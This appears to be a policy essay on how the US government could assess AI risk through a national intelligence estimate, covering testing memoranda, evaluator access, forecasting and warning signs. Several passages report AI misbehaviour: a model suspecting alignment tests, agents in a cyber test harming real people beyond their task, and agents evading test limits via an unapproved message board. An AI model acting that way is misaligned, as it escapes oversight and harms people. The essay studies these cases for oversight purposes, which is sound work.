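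These tests could greatly improve one part of the assessment. The British analysts of 2024 and 2025 had to infer how AI would help attackers, and a commercial model then made their assessment out of date. Officials who test a model before its wider release can measure some of its attack abilities directly and see an improvement before criminals have access to it. The order also created a clearinghouse where the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work with companies to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Its records could show whether AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

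However, the order covers only cyber abilities. It does not require tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would evade human control, the other two subjects of the scientists' report. Developers can also refuse access, so the government might never receive the models it most needs to test. The order gives the DNI no role, so Clayton has to get the results from the National Security Agency, which belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

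### What changed between the two security memoranda

President Biden had ordered a wider set of assessments in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), whose text appears in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). It assigned much of the testing to the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that the Trump administration later renamed. Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, three days after his order on cyber tests.

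| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | The National Security Agency builds classified tests of how models could speed up attacks | No specific tests, but the June order covers them |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The Energy Department tests models and sends the president a yearly assessment | No equivalent |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Departments plan classified tests within 210 days | No equivalent |
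| Models that act on their own | The AI Safety Institute tests at least two frontier models, including for autonomous malicious behaviour | Agencies research how to keep the systems they use controllable |
| Foreign threats | ODNI reviews intelligence priorities and lists ways foreigners could disrupt the AI supply chain | The DNI gives priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the country |
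| Regular reports to the president on models' dangers | Yearly, from the institute and the Energy Department | None |

The AI Safety Institute's yearly reports would have been particularly useful to the task force. The institute had to summarise its findings on frontier models, judge whether anyone needed to reduce the risks, and state whether its testing methods were adequate. The statement on testing methods resembles a confidence level, because the president could have used it to judge how far to trust the findings. The first report was due in July 2025, so a second would have been available when the task force began work.

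Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The text of Trump's memorandum supports that reading, since it mostly directs agencies to buy and use AI faster, and its testing duties concern systems that the government itself will use. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risk and a set of standard test methods. Trump announced the task force the next day.

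The comparison has limits. Both memoranda have classified annexes, which might contain further duties. The Energy Department may also continue testing models under its ordinary powers, since ending the requirement to test does not forbid testing. Trump's memorandum directly orders the DNI to analyse foreign AI technology, uses and policies, which the agencies need to do for an NIE, but it leaves much less in place for judging the dangers of American models.

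Responsibility is also spread across the government. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* notes that the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, reviews several of the documents that Trump's memorandum requires, including the joint security strategy. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security share the work under the June order. A task force with access to all of them could at least gather their results in one place.

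### How it differs from an estimate

| | NIE | The task force's report |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Intelligence analysts or an outside expert, under the National Intelligence Council | Four officials lead the work, and science advisers write a separate report |
| Coordination | Agencies' representatives agree the text line by line | No known procedure of this kind |
| Dissent | An agency can record its disagreement | No known right to do so |
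| Probabilities | Analysts must use official terms when they put odds into words | No known requirement |
| Policy | No recommendations, by custom | Recommendations are a main purpose |
| Subject | Foreign developments | American companies and models as well |
| Readers | The president, senior officials and two committees of Congress | Trump and Wiles, with no known duty to inform Congress |

The task force's greatest advantage is its wider scope, which lets it examine American developers and consider what the government should do about them. It also has enough time, roughly six times what the agencies had for the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

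The task force's members may still hide important disagreements, because they have to negotiate over what to do, whereas an NIE's drafters negotiate over what is true. Suppose two departments both recommend voluntary testing. One thinks the danger is small, while the other thinks it is large but expects Congress to reject anything stronger. The president would see the shared recommendation and not learn that they disagree about the danger. The Energy Department and the CIA reached a similar false agreement over Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002.

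The task force is also not required to give probabilities, which matters for the same reason. Every member would easily accept a statement that AI "could" disable a power grid, just as statements about what missiles "could" do were easy to accept in 1999. Such a statement would not help Trump decide whether to spend money on power grids or on detecting new diseases. The task force is free to give probabilities and record objections, and Clayton's office has the rules and trained staff to do it.

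### One official for intelligence and policy

A DNI normally tells the president what is happening and leaves others to argue over the response, but Clayton now also takes part in that debate. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes him as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also run a working group on the September accord.

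There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Clayton can ask all 18 intelligence organisations for evidence and see secret reports that a civilian adviser might never know about. Because he will bear the consequences of the policy, he has a reason to ask analysts for judgements precise enough to act on. Officials received warnings about pandemics for years without preparing enough, and a DNI who helps make policy could press for action on a warning about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, also supports a strong government role. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work but that safety and public trust also need the government's cooperation.

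Early reactions to Clayton in Washington were mostly positive, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), which includes a description of him as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". The article also reports that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

The objection to the arrangement would apply to anyone in his job, because people who help run a policy have a reason to believe it is working. If intelligence analysts found that companies were ignoring the accord, they would have to report it to the man responsible for making it succeed. His predecessor dismissed the heads of the National Intelligence Council in 2025 after it contradicted the president, so analysts may soften such a finding without being asked.

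George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, described this danger to Congress in 1987. He said Reagan had received wrong information about Iran partly because the CIA was too involved in carrying out the policy. Shultz wanted officials to keep intelligence analysis separate from policymaking.

So far, Clayton has spoken publicly as a policymaker. With the three vice chairs, he warned companies that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan reported that on CNBC the morning after the first meeting, Clayton called it "very good" and said it built on the accord. Neither statement includes a judgement of how dangerous AI is.

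As DNI, he can also authorise an NIE on the foreign side of the problem without waiting for Congress or the White House to request one. The agencies could then record their odds and dissents in a document separate from the task force's recommendations. He would still have an interest in the result, because the estimate would go out under his name, but readers could see where the policy departed from the analysis.

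## How a government-wide estimate of AI threats could be made

Nobody appears to have published a call for an NIE on AI risk as a whole. The closest proposal is H.R. 6909, the U.S. House bill that would order an NIE on Chinese AI systems. Other published plans are mostly for a stronger civilian testing office that would warn the president directly. An official who wanted a broader estimate would have to write its terms of reference from scratch, although earlier estimates show which mistakes to avoid.

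### Sample terms of reference

The terms should ask about events that someone can check later. British analysts were almost certain in 2024 that AI would make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging, and nobody has yet been able to confirm it. If the agencies began work in January 2027, the terms could ask for the probability of five events by the end of 2028:

| Threat | Event | AI's part in it |
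|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | An attack cuts off power, water or emergency care for at least a million Americans for a day | AI found the flaw or carried out most of the steps |
| Biological attack | An attacker releases a pathogen or toxin that kills at least 100 people | A model gave help that the attacker could not have found elsewhere |
| Influence operations | A foreign government's fake recording or video causes officials to halt or change voting somewhere | AI produced the fake |
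| Military use | A nuclear-armed rival lets a system attack people without a human approving each strike | AI chose the targets |
| Loss of control | A system runs for 30 days on computers its operator does not control, and nobody can stop it | No person told it to |

Specialists would argue about each of these thresholds, but without them, agencies could agree on the wording of a judgment while picturing different events. The officials whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed may have had different events in mind when they gave odds that AI would operate outside human control.

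Given how quickly the British forecasts aged, nobody can give useful odds on AI more than about two years ahead. But a government that wants to replace transformers on the power grid or build vaccine factories has to plan much further ahead, so the terms could call for a second, looser section on how each danger might develop by 2036. The terms should also call for both what is likely and what is possible. The odds should come first, because readers of the missile estimates remembered the "could" and forgot the rest. Drafters would then describe the worst plausible version of each event and how much warning the government would get.

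The hardest part to define is the baseline, meaning how bad the threats would be if AI weren't making them worse. Attackers and defenders already use AI, so nobody can observe a world without it. Drafters could use records from before late 2022, when ChatGPT made language models popular, though much else has changed since then. Or they could estimate how dangerous 2028 would be if everyone had only the models of January 2027. The second baseline is more useful for decisions, because officials can't uninvent existing models. But it leaves out any harm that AI has already added, so the estimate should also give the pre-ChatGPT figure where records exist.

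A single estimate would let the president compare the five dangers and decide where to spend money. Five separate estimates could each be written by specialists in that danger, and the agencies could replace the cyber estimate without having to debate the biology one again. A short joint paper with five annexes would keep most of the advantages of both.

Drafters also need a way to handle disagreement about where AI is heading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three camps. One regards AI as an overhyped "mirage", another regards it as a "normal technology" comparable to steam or electricity, and the third expects "autonomous power", meaning systems that people may be unable to control. Suppose the agencies put the chance of the loss-of-control event at zero if the first camp is right, 1 per cent if the second is, and 20 per cent if the third is. If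 they give the camps weights of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, the overall chance is 6.5 per cent, and 6 of those 6.5 points come from the third camp. Readers could then see that the disagreement is almost entirely about whether that camp is right. The federation also suggests asking what evidence would support or challenge each claim, and whether it would arrive in time to act on.

### A worked example

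Suppose ten serious cyber attacks a year threaten the power grid, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each attack then has a 99.5 per cent chance of failing. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.951. That leaves a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one disaster that year. For n attacks that each succeed with probability p, the formula is:

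chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Now suppose AI triples the number of attacks and doubles their chance of success. Then suppose defenders use AI too, and cut that chance to 0.4 per cent.

| Case | Attacks a year | Chance that each succeeds | Yearly chance of a disaster | Official term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | Almost no chance (remote) |
| AI helps only attackers | 30 | 1% | 26.0% | Unlikely (improbable) |
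| AI helps both sides | 30 | 0.4% | 11.3% | Very unlikely (highly improbable) |

AI in attackers' hands raises the threat by about 21 percentage points, from 4.9% to 26%. AI-aided defence removes nearly 15 of those points, so the net effect of AI is an increase of 6.4 points. In the last case, each attack is less likely to succeed than before AI, but the danger has more than doubled because there are three times as many attacks.

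By the same formula, the yearly chance of a disaster would be 14 per cent if AI only tripled the number of attacks, and 9.6 per cent if it only doubled their success rate. An official with these numbers would look first for ways to reduce the number of attacks. Over ten years with no further change, the chances of at least one disaster in the three earlier cases would be 39, 95 and 70 per cent.

The official probability terms are too coarse for this work. If the first figure were 5.1 per cent, it and the third would both count as "very unlikely", and a reader would not learn that the danger had more than doubled. Drafters should print the numbers beside the terms and show how far the answer depends on their guesses. If the success rate with AI could be anything from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the yearly chance in the second case runs from 14 to just over 45 per cent, or from "very unlikely" to "roughly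 even chance", so drafters should give that judgement low confidence.

All of this assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true. Many attackers may use the same newly discovered flaw. In the extreme case, all 30 attacks would succeed or fail together, so there would be a 1 per cent chance of 30 disasters that year and a 99 per cent chance of none. Drafters should give the chance of several disasters at once as well as the chance of at least one, because a country that can repair one regional blackout may be unable to repair five.

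The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and by consequence. The example changes the threat (the number of attacks) and the vulnerability (the success rate) but not the consequence (the damage from each disaster). If AI raised each of the three by 20 per cent, the risk would rise by 73 per cent.

An NIE confined to foreign developments could estimate the number of foreign attacks but not how well American defences would stop them. Drafters would have to get an estimate of how well the defences would work from electricity companies and the Department of Homeland Security. That part of the work would be a net assessment, even if it were called something else.

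### The limits on collection at home

The law limits how intelligence agencies can collect the evidence that American companies hold about frontier models. The National Security Act of 1947 gives the CIA no police or subpoena powers and no role in internal security. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, allows all intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore United States persons.

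The order also bars every agency except the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The government generally needs a warrant from a special court to intercept an American's communications for foreign intelligence, and must show probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Congress and successive presidents made these rules after investigators in the 1970s found that the CIA and the National Security Agency had spied on Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War.

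The rules still let agencies use published research and anything a company gives them voluntarily. Agencies may also investigate a foreign government that tries to steal an American model. But they have much less scope to find out whether that model deceives its own developer, unless the developer tells them.

Domestic departments can also compel companies to provide information. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports, and the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report large training projects. Departments can give the DNI information that bears on national security, although other laws protect trade secrets. Officials would need to use these powers for the departments' own purposes. If companies believed that a consumer protection inquiry was secretly collecting information for the CIA, they would tell both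 agencies less and would probably sue.

The main voluntary route is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly called the AI Safety Institute. It has testing agreements with developers including OpenAI and xAI, but it is very small. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 and its total funding since it was founded at $30 million, compared with more than $330 million for its British counterpart. The think tank, which is close to the Trump administration, wants Congress to give CAISI $50–100 million a year.

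Voluntary access may not last. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects companies to share less as the drawbacks of openness grow. It recommends that the White House's science office and CAISI prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails. It also asks Congress to protect employees who report dangers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline and resident inspectors like those at nuclear power stations. Resident inspectors would notice things that companies did not think to report, but they might also grow too friendly with the people they inspect.

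### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The company hoped to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out holding shares in the company.

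In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. These findings affect almost every part of an AI estimate, because each forecast depends on how quickly models improve.

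Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use it. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. An intelligence analyst would therefore know what a competent team had concluded but could not check its reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have interpreted it differently.

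The British Parliament ran into the same obstacle when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. The company refused in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), though it accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne replied that day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Intelligence agencies handle secrets every day, so they could offer a company stronger guarantees than a parliamentary committee can. They should settle the terms before the work begins, so that at least a few cleared officials can read the evidence behind a conclusion.

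Reading only the public version can mislead. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

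Tests of the models themselves have a different weakness, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Britain's AI Security Institute examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

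Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no bad behaviour. If the trials represent ordinary use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. From those 40, the testers can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 7 per cent. The other 960 trials are still some evidence, because the model may have behaved the same way despite its suspicion. But drafters who rely on such tests should lower their confidence and look for evidence from ordinary use.

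Testing can also cause harm. In August the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff paused the riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began watching tests as they ran. By 1 October they could resume most of the work. These precautions were necessary, but a test with less internet access is less like a real attack, so its results are weaker evidence of what attackers could do.

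Even so, a government testing body is probably the best single source for an estimate. An AI Security Institute factsheet describes testing models before and after release and working closely with the NCSC. That work lets testers compare a model's abilities with what attackers are doing. In December 2026, the institute was still testing the most capable models before their release, according to *USA*, a parliamentary question and its answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026). American drafters could ask both CAISI and Britain for results.

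### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

The best evidence on the accuracy of ordinary intelligence forecasts comes from *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts about world affairs, mainly in the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they considered likely happened more often than their odds implied, and those they considered unlikely happened less often. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

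This is a much better record than the famous failures suggest, but the analysts chose what to forecast, and many of the questions were easy. Most were about the near future, when little usually changes. Later studies are less favorable. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded was more accurate than American intelligence reports on the same questions. Mandel objected that the reports gave few explicit odds, so the researchers had asked other people to infer them from the text. Those readers may have introduced some of the apparent error.

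Jeffrey Friedman tested nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. The officials answered quick questions on many subjects, whereas the Canadians wrote about countries they studied full time, and managers reviewed their drafts. Officials who give odds outside their speciality, as most would on AI, may resemble Friedman's group more than the Canadians.

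AI has also surprised specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked skilled forecasters and subject experts how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average the forecasters said about 2 per cent and the experts about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One event can't show that either group was badly calibrated, since events with a 9 per cent chance sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated AI progress on other questions.

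The Canadian result therefore probably applies to part of an AI estimate. Analysts who have studied China's army for years may be good at forecasting whether its leaders will let machines choose targets. They have no comparable record of forecasting how soon a model will be able to design a pathogen. For such questions, the drafters could ask AI researchers and trained forecasters for separate odds and print them beside the agencies' own.

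Somebody should score the forecasts, whoever makes them. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasts of five rare disasters over two years would give far too few results to judge a forecaster. Each annex should therefore include perhaps 20 smaller forecasts, such as whether a developer will report another escape from a test within six months.

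### Who should lead

The published plans would give CAISI the central role. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. If intelligence pointed to imminent or critical danger, the director could put an AI threat assessment in the President's Daily Brief, issue a "Critical AI Threat Warning" and call an emergency meeting of senior officials. The memo estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Part of that would pay for a computing centre secure enough to prevent foreign governments from stealing a developer's model held there.

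CNAS also proposes making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks. It recommends a working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office that would report regularly to Congress. The America First Policy Institute proposes that CAISI collect confidential reports from companies and send senior officials, including the DNI, a quarterly report, with a classified annex, on AI competition.

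CAISI's engineers can test a model, which few intelligence analysts can do, and the limits on domestic spying do not apply to a civilian office that companies invite in. But CAISI can't spy on China's army to learn its plans. It also belongs to a department whose main job is to help American business, and the America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to be industry's "front door" for requests such as deregulation. Staff who help a company get rid of a rule would find it awkward to warn the president about that company's model.

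The NIC has access to secret reports and has rules for expressing probability and dissent, but it has little technical expertise and must keep out of American companies' affairs. The most workable arrangement would be for the NIC to lead, with CAISI as a full co-drafter. CAISI would be responsible for the judgements on what models can do and could dissent from the rest. Homeland Security could supply the evidence on domestic defences. This assessment would be broader than a normal NIE, so the president might have to order it as a national assessment, with the NIE as its foreign part.

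The Daily Brief proposal would complement the estimate. If a test showed that a model could disable power stations, the warning should not wait for 18 agencies to agree on its wording. But a warning written overnight has had no outside review and records no dissent, and a president who receives several false alarms will stop reading the warnings. The estimate would give the president carefully considered odds to help judge each new one.

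### How often to update it

A yearly estimate with shorter revisions in between seems the best compromise. If models now improve twice as fast as they did until late 2025, an estimate goes out of date in half the time. Quarterly reports would be more current, but agencies that had to negotiate a full text every three months would have little time to gather evidence. They would probably copy most of the previous version, as drafters already tend to do.

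Even a quick review takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed models as they stood on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. The agencies could rewrite the full estimate every January and revise only the odds each quarter, with a sentence explaining each change. This would also let readers tell whether the odds changed because the danger changed or because the question did.

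### What to publish

In 2024 ODNI released the unclassified key judgements of an NIE on conflict "in the gray zone", meaning hostile acts short of war, through 2030. The case for publishing an AI estimate is even stronger, because hospitals, electricity companies and AI developers would have to act on it, and most of their staff have no security clearance. Outside researchers could also correct technical mistakes if the estimate were public.

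A government would have good reasons to withhold some of the estimate. A detailed account of how AI helps someone make a pathogen would help future attackers. Companies would stop cooperating if their secrets were published. Drafters who expect publication may also write more cautiously, and Congress or the press may present a 26 per cent chance as a certainty.

The public version could include every key judgement with its odds, confidence level and dissents, and leave out recipes, sources and company data. It should copy METR's practice of stating where missing evidence affected the conclusions. The official who approves it should also check that its wording is no more certain than that of the secret version. The 2002 public paper on Iraq was worded with more certainty than the secret version.

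### How to record dissent

Each agency could write down its own odds before they all meet, and the estimate could print every figure. Suppose four agencies put the chance of an event at 5 per cent and a fifth puts it at 60 per cent. The average is 16 per cent, which matches no agency's view. If only the fifth agency has tested the model, its figure may be the one to act on. The estimate should therefore give each agency's reasons and the evidence it had seen, so that readers can give more weight to the better-informed agencies.

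A president who sees five different odds may pick the most convenient, and an agency may exaggerate its own to attract attention. The lead drafter could reduce the first problem by giving a single best estimate before the list of agency figures. Scoring the accuracy of each agency's estimates over several years would discourage exaggeration.

Outside evaluators should also be able to dissent, and METR has given useful examples. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a distinction that a simple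 vote for or against the report could not have expressed.

### Which warning signs to track

The House of Commons science committee called attention to one possible sign in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had first got round their test limits by communicating through a message board that nobody had approved. The committee asked what companies had to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. An estimate could track this and several other signs:

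| Sign | Who would see it first | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Developers and their evaluators | METR put Anthropic's rate of improvement at about twice the earlier one |
| Agents coordinate without permission | Developers | OpenAI's agents did so in July |
| Models recognise tests | Testing bodies | One model considered the possibility in 96% of cases |
| Attackers exploit new flaws sooner | Security agencies and companies | Agencies report this, without figures |
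| Novices complete dangerous laboratory tasks with AI's help | Government laboratories | Some developers could not rule it out |
| A rival gives AI a part in launching nuclear weapons | Intelligence agencies | None that is public |

A sign is useful only if officials have decided beforehand how they will respond to it. Wasil and colleagues want the government to set "triggers" that activate a response plan, and to practise these plans in regular drills. In their hypothetical scenario, which is not a forecast, one generation of models makes a company's research two or three times faster and the next speeds it up tenfold, after which the company loses control. METR's figure measures how fast models improve, not how much they speed up research. But a planner could reasonably ask what the government would do if the rate of improvement doubled again.

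Fixed triggers can fail in two ways. If the threshold is too low, officials will get used to false alarms. If it is precise and crossing it has serious consequences, a company will have a reason to measure itself just below it. An outside evaluator or testing body should therefore decide whether a developer has crossed the threshold, and should have access to the raw figures as well as the developer's summary.
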